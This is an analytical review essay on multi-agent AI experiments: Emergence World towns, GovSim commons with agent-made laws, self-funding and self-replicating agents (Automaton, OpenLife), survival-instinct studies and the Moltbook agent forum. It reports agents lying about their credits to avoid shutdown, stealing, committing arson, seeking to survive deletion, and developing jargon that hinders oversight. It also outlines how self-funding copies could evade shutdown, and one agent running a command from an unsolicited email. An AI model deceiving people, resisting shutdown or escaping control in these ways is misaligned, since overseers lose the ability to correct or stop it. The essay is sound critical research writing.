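The crime totals include only successful attempts to punch someone, steal credits or set fire to a building, and exclude lies and threats. Agents have a separate tool for each of the three counted acts.

To find lies, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions in the five towns, then checked what it flagged against the towns' records. In the most common confirmed lie, an agent told the others that it had no credits and would soon shut down when the ledger showed that it still had some. The Claude town had the most, with 18, but it lasted nearly four times as long as the Grok town, and both towns averaged about one a day. A lie told to five agents also counted as five lies. Even so, there was a fair amount of cheating in the Claude town, which had no crimes.

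The check also caught many false alarms. The model had several times flagged an agent as a liar for truthfully reporting a theft or a fire. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two such deals across all five towns, and the recipient returned the money in one of them. Counting suspicious-sounding messages would have greatly overstated the amount of corruption.

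The published crime figures are inconsistent. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, whereas the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper gives an agent called Flora 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another. The 237 violations also include one threat, which the paper's definition excludes. The exact totals therefore deserve little weight, although the order of the five towns is the same either way.

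### Claude agents in mixed company

The two Claude agents in the mixed town were Kade, a "risk researcher", and Lovely, a "community anchor". Emergence AI wrote that Claude agents had been peaceful by themselves but took up intimidation and theft when placed with other models. It concluded that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The evidence is three actions by Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely committed none. Lovely spent part of its time on a statistical study of aggression in the town and a brick monument to the dead agents.

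Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's standards shift towards those of the agents around it. Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation, because it targeted only the agent that had burned its house and showed no sign of becoming more willing to harm anyone else. Nobody burned houses in the all-Claude town, so Kade might have reacted the same way there if another agent had burned its house. Whatever the cause, a test among peaceful agents would have missed the behaviour.

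The Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, a drop that Akkil and colleagues attribute to the calmer majority around them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, filling three of the ten jobs, so the two figures cover different sets of characters. Jobs don't fully explain the violations either. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of them, while Anchor, also on Gemini, committed three, even though its job description called for physical confrontations.

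### A town built for conflict

The designers gave the agents tools for punching, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. On every turn, each agent's instructions listed punching among the ways to restore its "influence", then added that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters bent on "destruction, revenge, or chaos". Blackbox was instructed in its job description to take what it could. A model that treats all this as a game may commit crimes because it takes such wording as a cue to do so. In *The World that deleted itself*, reamby similarly argues that the whole experiment's results reflect a designed environment as well as the models.

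All five towns had the same script, so the script can't explain why the Gemini agents used the arson tool and the Claude agents didn't. But it makes the difference harder to interpret, because Gemini 3 Flash may be more willing to harm others or only more willing to play a villain. Anyone who wants to put the model in charge of real equipment needs to know which is true, and it isn't possible to tell from this experiment.

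The same doubt applies to the episode that drew the most dramatic coverage, in which Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The software had instructed Mira to keep a diary and given it a place, labelled its "soul", to record its deepest convictions. A language model in that position tends to write this way, so the entry is weak evidence that Mira felt despair or anything else.

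Emergence AI ran each town several times but reported one run of each, which it describes as representative. It says the general pattern was the same every time but the numbers varied. It does not say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a Grok town always or only usually dies out.

Most of the models were also cheap, chosen because a 15-day run is expensive, and all are now old. The Grok version had its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet is a mid-range model, and Anthropic's smaller Haiku line would have been a closer match for GPT-5-mini. Akkil and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking, but much of the press did so, and heise online's *Research simulation* presented the experiment as a test of how different models would rule the world.

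Emergence AI sells agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in results about which agents people can trust. Its post ends by calling for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software that engineers can mathematically prove is safe. The company didn't test this idea in any of the five towns, though it may be a good one. To its credit, it released the agents' instructions and the logs, without which outsiders could not have found most of these weaknesses.

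### Is 98% approval a good sign?

Akkil and colleagues consider a town healthy when between 55% and 85% of votes are in favour. Above that range, they suspect that the agents are approving everything as a formality. The Claude town was above it. heise online offered two possible explanations, that the laws were all sensible or that the town resembled East Germany.

The 98% figure is hard to interpret because a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting usually ended at about the sixth supporting vote. Three of the ten agents may therefore never have voted on a typical law, and the figure doesn't include their views.

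Ten copies of one model are also likely to find the same arguments convincing, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a law than agreement among ten different people. Copies can still disagree, as the ten Gemini agents often did when voting. All the agents were told to weigh each proposal rather than vote for everything.

It would be more useful to know whether the Claude agents could recognise a bad law. The researchers could have tested this by having one agent propose a plainly harmful law and watching the vote, but they did not.

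### Newer models under pressure

They came closer to such a test in September 2026 with Emergence World 2, which ran for 16 days with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven towns, while La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports eight. This time the researchers deliberately disturbed the towns with phishing messages, misinformation and a false report that human lawmakers were about to shut down the agents' world.

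Barkley reports that in one case, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a member of their group. Agents also looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed people might end the experiment. A 70% threshold is meant to prevent rash decisions, but it gives no protection when most voters believe the same falsehood.

The Grok town, this time running a newer Grok model, died out on the fourth day again. Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* attributes this to the agents running out of energy after they failed to cooperate. The repeat makes it less likely that the first collapse was a fluke.

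The agents also developed jargon. La Nación reports that the researchers could not understand nearly 55% of messages in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town, but mostly under 5% in the towns that ran on Qwen and Mistral. One phrase, "ledger remembers who", a warning that no deed would go unpunished, appeared almost 5,000 times. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, sees signs that the agents were trying to be less transparent. Jargon alone is poor evidence of that, since most groups that work together for long develop some. But it hinders oversight whatever the motive, because people can't tell what a law permits if it is written in terms that only the agents understand.

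### A lake that can run out

All of these towns had a town hall, so Emergence World can't show whether self-government made any difference. The Claude agents might have been just as peaceful without laws. To find out, researchers need to compare groups of the same agents with and without the power to make rules.

A commons is a resource that many people share and that each can overuse. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that human communities have kept fisheries and pastures going for generations under rules they made themselves. GovSim, a 2024 test by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, put language models in a similar position. In each round, the agents privately decide how many fish to take from a shared lake, and then they talk. The remaining fish multiply before the next round. Each agent gains by taking more, but if all of them do so, the lake is soon empty. Larger models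 did better, but the agents could only make promises to one another, not pass binding rules.

Gregory Rehm of Meta added one in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026), the study behind GovSim-SelfGovern. After each catch, the five agents discuss the state of the lake and may write a law as a short program. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move money between the agents and a shared treasury, or expel a member. The software first tests the law on a copy of the game. If the program fails, its author receives the error message and has two chances to repair it. If it works, the agents see a summary with a preview of its effects and decide by majority vote. If the law passes, the software runs it in every round from then on. Unlike the ban on arson in Emergence World, a fine or an expulsion therefore does not depend on anyone's willingness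 to obey.

The fish that remain after each catch double in number, up to the most that the lake can hold:

next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch))

If the lake is full at 100 units, the agents can take 50, and the remaining 50 will double to 100 again. Each of the five agents needs 7 units per round, or 35 in total, so there is plenty. Rehm also ran two harder versions. In one, the capacity shrinks to 65, which allows a lasting catch of 32.5. That is slightly too little, so the group must save during the early rounds. In the other, the capacity shrinks to 56, which allows a lasting catch of 28, exactly enough for four agents. Any agent that can't meet its needs from its catch or its savings drops out for good.

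### What the laws achieved

Rehm ran each condition 40 times, five times with each of eight models from four companies. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved. Expelling a member did not count as a failure, so a successful group could end with fewer than five agents.

When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 groups succeeded with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. The average number of survivors rose from 3.1 to 4.0. After correction for the study's six comparisons, the p-value is 0.21, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the gain may be due to chance. In the version that required saving, two of 40 groups succeeded with laws and two of 40 without. In the harshest version, one group succeeded with laws and none without.

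In the harshest version, the agents could see from the arithmetic that somebody had to be expelled, and they often proposed it, but they voted the proposals down. Across all three versions, the agents passed 35% of proposed laws that limited catches but only 1.6% of those whose preview named an agent to be expelled.

Rehm then took an expulsion law from one of the runs and had the models vote on versions of it about 2,400 times. When the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion was delayed to a later round, so the preview showed no effects, 55% were. Showing the voters the complete program did not close the gap, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words. A harmful law could therefore pass if its effects came too late to appear in the preview.

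Adding one sentence to the ballot could also raise the share of agents that approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Self-interest affected votes too. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent.

Three changes to the rules help explain why groups failed. Letting the models reason at length before they proposed and voted raised the number of successes in the harshest version from one to 11 out of 40, and all 11 groups succeeded by expelling members. Starting the game with 100 units in the treasury also produced 11 successes, but in ten of them all five agents survived, because the agents voted to share the money out. Letting one agent pass laws on its own produced only six successes, even though that agent could push through every expulsion it wanted, so the voters' reluctance was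 not the only problem. All seven groups that first expelled someone in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the second half of the game. Timing may therefore have mattered too, although the samples are small and groups that act early may be stronger in other ways.

It is debatable whether the reluctance to expel was a failure. Rehm's measure counts an expulsion as better than starvation, but many people would be more worried by agents that readily voted to remove a named colleague, and the groups with a full treasury did well without doing so.

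### Elected leaders

Groups can also choose a leader instead of passing laws. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Every round, four candidates each write a plan for the lake, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Everyone then fishes in private. Only the leader sees what each agent took, and it reports to the group, truthfully or not, before the discussion begins.

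The researchers gave each candidate an attitude, expressed as an angle. At 0 degrees a candidate cares only about its own catch, at 45 degrees it cares equally about its own and the others', and at 90 degrees it cares only about the others'. A candidate with a negative angle wants the others to do badly. The candidates ranged from "altruistic" (above 57 degrees) to "competitive" (below minus 12).

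Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare scores by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. Voters mostly chose candidates who wanted the whole group to do well. As Rehm points out, the leader's plan was not binding, so each agent still decided how much to catch. The improvement therefore came from persuasion and a common plan.

It is less clear that the voting itself was responsible. The leaderless groups contained only agents with no special attitude, whereas the groups with elections included four candidates, some of whom were instructed to care about others. The groups with elections also had a written plan in every round and a report on the catch. Any of these might have helped without an election. Groups also don't always do best under kind leaders. Faulkner and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a space colony in which less altruistic leaders kept the colony alive longer, possibly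 because they were better at pressing the others to contribute.

### Whether rules can do what training does not

The lake experiments are some evidence that laws or leaders can help a group of agents without any change to the models. Groups with laws or leaders tended to last longer than groups of the same models without them when there was enough for everyone. An agent that would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same needs a rule, or at least a plan that everyone has heard, rather than better values. Training each agent separately cannot provide that.

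Emergence World suggests the opposite. Its towns all had the same constitution and voting procedure, but the number of crimes ranged from none to 683. The Gemini agents added 12 articles to their constitution while burning down buildings, and the GPT-5-mini agents never cast a vote. Institutions that agents run for themselves depend on the agents' judgement, so they inherit many of the faults they are supposed to correct. In GovSim-SelfGovern, for example, the models' dislike of a named victim determined the results of expulsion votes far more than the state of the lake did.

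The dependable way to enforce a rule is to put it in software that the agents can't change, as in Dochkina's innermost ring, and Akkil and colleagues recommend the same. If the designers had left out the arson tool, none of the towns would have had arson. The software in GovSim-SelfGovern rejected any law that created money from nothing, even if the majority wanted it. But such safeguards work only against harms that a designer has foreseen, and lying is much harder to block this way than arson.

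Laws that agents write and software enforces might address some of the remaining harms, but they are also risky because the software will keep enforcing a bad law until the agents repeal it. Nobody has yet tried such laws on agents inclined to harm one another. The agents in Rehm's lake were shortsighted at worst. A harder test would be to let the Gemini town pass laws that the software enforces, and compare it with a second Gemini town that has no town hall.

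## Agents that must earn money to keep running

In Emergence World, an agent that ran out of credits died only in a simulation. Some developers now apply a similar rule with real money, so their agents must pay for their own computing and stop when they can't. An agent that earned enough could keep running after everyone had stopped paying for it, which would remove one of the simplest ways to stop a program. In the best-documented attempt so far, six agents ran for about twelve weeks, and none earned enough to pay for its own computing.

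### Automaton

The developer Sigil Wen released Automaton in February 2026 under the name Conway Research. It is open-source software for an agent with a wallet of stablecoins, digital money whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Wen, reports that the agent can rent computers, buy web domains and pay for its use of a language model without a person approving each purchase. It can also edit its own code and move to a newer model. Bankless explains that the agent keeps checking its balance, spends less when money is short and stops running when the balance reaches zero.

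Conway Research goes further, describing an automaton as self-improving and self-replicating, with "no human operator required". There is little independent evidence for this. Bankless found no breakthrough in any single component and describes the design as existing parts combined around the need to earn. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post written in the voice of an agent on Conway's servers, Tiphis reports paying for its own computing for more than 230 hours. But that shows only that the wallet had money in it, which could have come from a person or from the agent's starting balance.

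The agents also depend on people more than the description suggests. Wen bought the servers that many of them were meant to run on. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the project relies on large technology companies' infrastructure, according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. An Automaton that covered all its bills would still stop if one of these companies refused to serve it.

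Buterin's main complaint was about usefulness. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his warning against lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, which he said leads to "slop" instead of work that helps people. An agent that depends on customers has to please them, but it can also get money from speculators. PANews describes a token that was said to pass some of its transaction fees to Wen, and traders could profit from it whether or not any agent did useful work. PANews also reports that supporters think the experiment deserves encouragement even though it is immature.

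### What an agent needs to survive and to copy itself

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three loops that could let an agent sustain itself without continuing human help. In the economic loop, the agent earns money and spends it on running costs. In the replication loop, it uses savings to rent another computer and start a copy, which can also earn money and copy itself. In the adaptation loop, it tests changes to its strategy or code and reverses those that fail.

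Qu and colleagues divide the path to full independence into four levels:

- At level 1, a person pays for the agent and can end it by stopping the program or withdrawing its access.
- At level 2, the agent covers its own costs but runs in one place, so the hosting company can shut it down however rich it is.
- At level 3, copies run in several places, and closing one leaves the others running.
- At level 4, the agents also adapt when prices, rules or markets change.

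The condition for level 2 is that expected income over some period at least equals running cost:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + computer rental + payment fees + failed attempts

Suppose an agent spends $10 a day and does programming jobs that pay $36 each. If it completes one every four days on average, it earns $9 a day and loses $1, so $600 in savings would last about 600 days. If it completes one every three days, it earns $12 a day and gains $2.

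An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money if it has little in reserve. Suppose the second agent starts with only $30 and has a one-in-three chance of a paid job each day. The chance that it gets no job in the first three days is (2/3)³, or about 30%, in which case it would have no money left for the fourth.

To copy itself, the agent needs a surplus that covers the cost of the copy. If a copy costs $100, including its starting money, a surplus of $2 a day pays for one every 50 days. Together, a hundred such agents would add two copies a day. Qu and colleagues' condition for a lasting population is that new working copies appear faster than outside parties shut them down. At that rate, the population would grow if providers shut down one copy a day and shrink if they shut down three. The example assumes that each agent's income doesn't fall as the population grows, which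 is unlikely if the agents all compete for the same jobs.

### Six agents with real money

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested the first condition on the open internet. From late March 2026, the researchers deployed six agents running on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents had long-term memory and online accounts but no assigned task, and were meant to support themselves from a starting balance of $600. None earned enough before the money ran out. On 9 May the researchers began paying a "basic income" of $15 a day to keep them running.

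In mid-June, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, which would have covered eight hours of the allowance. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first income any agent earned by itself.

Some of the early losses came from the set-up. The software woke sami every five minutes to look for something to do, which used 85% of sami's budget, according to sami openlife's *Week 1*. Masumori and colleagues give two broader reasons for the poor earnings: websites are built for human users and often block autonomous agents, and the models were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding ones that would earn money.

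*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, gives more quotable figures, but the same agent wrote it, so it describes part of the OpenLife experiment and is not separate evidence. Its spending figure is 79 days multiplied by a $30 daily budget, and sami (2026) had already given the same total for day 75. The starting balance and allowance in the researchers' paper add up to roughly half as much. The $50, supposedly for a single programming job in the second week, is also hard to reconcile with a first independent income of $5 in June. The post is at most an anecdote about an agent that cost far more than it earned.

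The researchers' allowance kept all six agents running, but popular accounts have turned the story into a success. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says that five agents ran out of money while sami survived as a freelancer.

OpenLife also provides only weak evidence that agents want to survive. The software's standard instructions told them not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed that clause and described the agents as "artificial life". The agents then did more without prompting, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from behaviour that emerged by itself. They saw no agent seize resources or try to escape its containment, though people monitored the agents and could stop any of them. The clearest safety problem was gullibility. One agent accepted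 an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender.

### Whether the need to survive changes behaviour

Bankless found it somewhat concerning that Automaton's goal is survival, given how far models already go to avoid being turned off. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for self-preserving behaviour in a simulated world based on Epstein and Axtell's artificial societies. Agents moved around a grid, lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Their instructions did not include a goal.

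In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence to tell the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. Three of the eight models always obeyed, while four obeyed in a third of trials.

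Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of genuine survival instincts, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so 83.3% would mean five attacks. The instructions also listed violence among the things an agent could do, as in Emergence World. In the poison test, even the models that always obeyed got only about half as far as they could on a safe path, presumably because the poison killed them. An agent that turned back may have valued its life, or it may have recognised that it couldn't fetch the treasure if it died.

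*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), published in August, reports a larger and better-controlled experiment. It had 24 worlds of six agents each, running on GPT or DeepSeek models for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. The only way to create energy was to solve one of three computer-security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, and the researchers prescribed no strategy.

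In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and produced 944 units. The paper's totals for days lived and model calls imply running costs of about 3,800 units, so work covered about a quarter of them. The agents lived mainly on their starting energy and lasted about 11 days on average. They made 86 transfers to one another, 30 of which kept alive an agent that couldn't otherwise have paid the next daily charge.

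Zhang and Shang then changed one thing at a time. When running out of energy no longer had any effect, the number of transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to one. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. These agents responded more to the consequences of running out of energy than to the instruction to survive. Competition for work didn't depend on survival. When energy was only a score, agents still made 36 promises of access to puzzles and traded votes for access five times.

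Every world elected a leader. The main comparison was between the half where the leader assigned the puzzles and the half where software assigned them at random. Giving leaders this control raised a combined measure of inequality in work and energy by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there were fewer days when nobody received any work. One candidate promised a voter a task, won the election, gave the tasks to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

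Zhang and Shang also ran one world without work, where the agents made no transfers. They conclude that exchange needs production. This is their weakest result because it rests on a single world. The six agents also stopped when they reached a limit on model calls, while they still had energy, so none needed a gift.

### What copying does to a fixed sum of money

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, September 2026) simulates what happens when self-funding programs copy themselves, which none of these experiments shows. The programs run on a network of rented servers, each of which has a Bitcoin wallet and shares openly licensed videos. They follow fixed rules and use no language model, so they are simpler than AI agents, but their finances work in the same way. Every 12 hours, each server checks whether to renew its lease or start a "child", a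 copy of itself. A server that is about to expire sends its remaining money to the richest server in the network.

Rent is €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day, so a server needs at least that much income to survive. To have a child, a typical server must still have 90 days' rent afterwards. The child receives 30 days' rent plus 40% of what the parent has left to give, which leaves the parent with

days of rent left = 0.6 × days of rent before − 6

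The parent therefore needs 160 days' rent, or about €523. It keeps 90 days' worth and the child gets 70.

In the first run, Dogariu and Pouwelse started one server with €10,000 and no further income. The network grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. Copying made the network larger and harder to stop by shutting down any one server, but it brought in no money. The same €10,000 would have kept a single server running for more than eight years.

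In the second run, the servers received income from outside. The network lasted all 510 days of the simulation, mostly with 40 to 80 servers, and had 268 births and 190 deaths. But the researchers had set the income at ten times the rent, partly to make up for a simulated payment system that lost about half of all payments. The run shows that the copying works when money is plentiful, but it didn't test whether anyone would pay for storage on this network, which costs about ten times the commercial rate.

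The second run also tested selection. Each child inherited its parent's "caution", with a small random change. This trait set how much money a server kept in reserve. While the servers had income, the less cautious ones reproduced about 50% faster, and they didn't die more often when the income stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. But on day 450 the high-caution group made up 43% of the network and the low-caution group 40%, so the evidence for a shift towards lower caution is mixed.

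### Why self-funding agents could be dangerous

Courts usually hold a developer or operator responsible for harm that software causes. Qu and colleagues argue that assigning responsibility becomes difficult once an agent has rewritten its own code and its copies have run for years without supervision. They suggest letting courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, while keeping anyone who enabled or profited from the agent liable. They also consider giving the agent limited legal personality, but warn that people could use this to shield themselves from liability.

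These agents will often have an owner to find, because developers have an incentive to keep a share of the earnings. Qu and colleagues expect the first agents that copy themselves to pay into a wallet shared with the developer or to hand over part of their surplus as a kind of tax. An owner is harder to find when somebody releases an agent anonymously, with its own wallet, as an experiment.

Another danger is that such agents may drift towards whatever makes money, including fraud, without anyone telling them to. If some copies try fraud and earn more than the honest ones, they can afford more copies, and the share of fraudulent agents grows. Qu and colleagues think safety training would reduce this risk but not remove it. However, fraudulent agents can only multiply this way if they earn more than they spend. Among agents that all lose money, as in OpenLife, selection can only favour the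 ones that run out more slowly.

Copies could also outlast their purpose. An agent set up to pay for a website might still be earning money and copying itself after the website has closed. Current designs make this less likely because their makers can still change the code. Every server in Dogariu and Pouwelse's network checks for new code once a minute, so a single change reaches all of them. Whoever controls the code can stop or redirect the whole network, but so can anyone who steals that access. The researchers plan to replace this mechanism with voting.

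### Poor earnings, suppliers and the case for openness

Sceptics can argue that agents earn too little for any of this to matter. Qu and colleagues accepted this for the near term, citing the Remote Labor Index, a test on freelance projects in which the best agent had succeeded 2.5% of the time. That result dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to current models. Even a high score would not show that an agent could support itself, because agents in the test are given projects, whereas a self-sustaining agent must also find customers, get paid and spend less on computing than it earns. OpenLife's agents failed largely at finding paid work. Still, poor earnings will probably only delay self-sustaining agents.

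Agents' dependence on suppliers is a better safeguard, because the companies that provide their models, computers and ways to receive money can refuse to serve them. Qu and colleagues argue that agents could spread across providers and countries, so refusals would make them rarer without eliminating them. They add that even a few could do a lot of damage, as networks of hijacked computers have done. Models that anyone can download also weaken the safeguard, and one of the OpenLife agents already used one. But an agent still has to run on somebody's computer, so Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual automated purchases of computing, making fully automated participation in markets more costly and checking in sensitive settings whether a user is human.

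In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues for building such agents openly and letting them own assets and trade as "economic peers" of humans. With millions of agents, people could not approve every payment, and agents without a recognised identity would operate in a legal vacuum. Xu would give each agent a digital identity with a public record of its work and misconduct, and have software hold a customer's payment until the agent finished the job. Public records would help investigators. But Xu would also let agents create identities without a human sponsor, so an agent with a bad record could start again under a new name. Losing its reputation would matter much less to an agent that commits a quick fraud than to one that needs long-term customers.

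Developers can be open about what their agents do and still control them. OpenLife's researchers publish their agents' activity, meter their money and can halt any of them. Under Qu and colleagues' shared-wallet arrangement, a developer could also hinder the agents or stop them from copying themselves by withdrawing the money, even if the agents had earned all of it.

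## Moltbook, and the claim that a closed AI society loses its safety training

None of the OpenLife agents earned enough to cover its own costs, but an agent whose owner pays for it can spend all day among other agents. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than 150,000 registered agents within three days. It became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete, though people turned out to be behind much of this activity. In February, researchers used Moltbook to support a mathematical claim that a society of agents which learns only from itself must lose its safety training, but their proof establishes less than they claim.

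### How agents join and what they post

Moltbook is a forum similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote in communities called "submolts", while people are only supposed to read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI assistants. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, had an AI assistant write all of the site's code.

Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) describes the sign-up procedure. An owner tells an agent to read a file of instructions, and the agent registers and receives an access key and a link that lets the owner claim the account. The instructions advise agents to come back every 30 minutes to read, reply and vote. An account can therefore stay active without further commands, although its owner may have decided what it should write about. Since February, the site has given posters a puzzle that language models solve faster than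 people, but a person can pass the puzzle to a model.

In Moltbook's first days, agents debated whether they were conscious, promoted cryptocurrencies, proposed a private language and spread "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent", but the screenshots that prompted his praise were fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Karpathy soon changed his mind and called Moltbook "a dumpster fire", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

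### How much people were behind

Within days of the launch, security researchers found that Moltbook had left its database open, so anyone could post as any agent. The data also showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset every access key.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate what agents posted by themselves from what people had prompted. An agent left alone wakes at set intervals, so its posts should be evenly spaced, but a person may prompt it at any time. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours and typically vary by one hour, the score is 0.25. Li treated agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those with scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents that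 posted at least five times in two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

These shares are rough, because a script that posts its owner's advertisements every hour would count as autonomous and an agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night might not. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owner's profile on X, showed no link with irregular timing. Li's main evidence comes from the shutdown. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, presumably because their owners were there to log them back in. But Li also writes that the regular agents resumed first because they needed no new login, which conflicts with this account.

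Li looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion came from accounts with irregular timing. The first call to act against humans came from an account in the middle range, and such calls fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the shutdown. The phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions, and the origin of the secret-language posts was unclear. No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence because Li could classify the timing of only four of the originators, and four agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time.

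Li has better evidence that humans controlled the number of comments. Four accounts wrote 32% of them, nearly all on 5 February, and when two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The most likely explanation is scripts, possibly run by a single operator.

### The sale to Meta and the site today

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum, and Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr joined its AI research division. TechRadar notes that the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents at the time, but that two independent studies found that far fewer were active. By 1 October the claimed total had reached 2.92 million, of which 214,000 had a verified owner.

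Exame sampled 24,538 posts from the site's first eight months and found that a few accounts had come to dominate it.

| Share of sampled posts | Early phase | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| From the ten most active accounts | 6% | 52% |
| About consciousness and existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Mentioning Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| About engineering agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| About security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

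The topic figures depend heavily on the choice of keywords. Li found Crustafarianism in only 0.51% of posts before the shutdown. Both studies show the same trend, though. The most popular posts in September were about practical matters, such as whether an agent's permission to act should expire. Exame does not attribute the change to Meta, since most of it came in June or later. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the site's public limit is one post every 30 minutes. Some comments included their own instructions, such as a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment.

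### Do agents warn one another?

An agent with access to its owner's files and accounts may carry out instructions it reads from a stranger. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how often such instructions appear and how other agents respond. Their sample contained 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They scored each post by dividing its number of cue words, such as "run", "use", "must" and "how to", by its length. They classed any post with a score above zero as "action-inducing", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) met that threshold.

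The researchers also used keywords to sort the comments into endorsement, norm enforcement (warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this"), toxicity and everything else. Most fell into the last group. Replies to action-inducing posts had a larger share of warnings than replies to other posts, and a slightly smaller share of endorsements. Insults were rare in both. Manik and Wang call the difference in warnings significant, but give its size only in a chart and describe no statistical test.

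The measures are crude. "I do not know what I should believe" counts as action-inducing, and a reply that praises advice on avoiding "risky" software can count as a warning. The researchers also do not know whether any agent followed an instruction. They assume that humans wrote none of the content, which Li's findings make doubtful. They also assume that the site has no central moderation, but Mediafax's *Moltbook* quotes Schlicht as saying that an AI agent called Clawd Clawderberg runs the site and deletes spam. Some of the worst posts may therefore have disappeared before other agents could object.

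Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that the group has norms of its own. A model that would warn a person about a dangerous command will probably warn another agent too. It would be better evidence if agents started giving warnings after receiving them, or avoided agents that ignored warnings.

### A crowd more than a society

Moltbook does have some structure. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As in human communities, activity is very unequal and interest in a post fades with time. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents do not interact at random, and that well-connected agents mostly deal with poorly connected ones. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reviews evidence that agents drift from their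 assigned roles towards content that wins upvotes.

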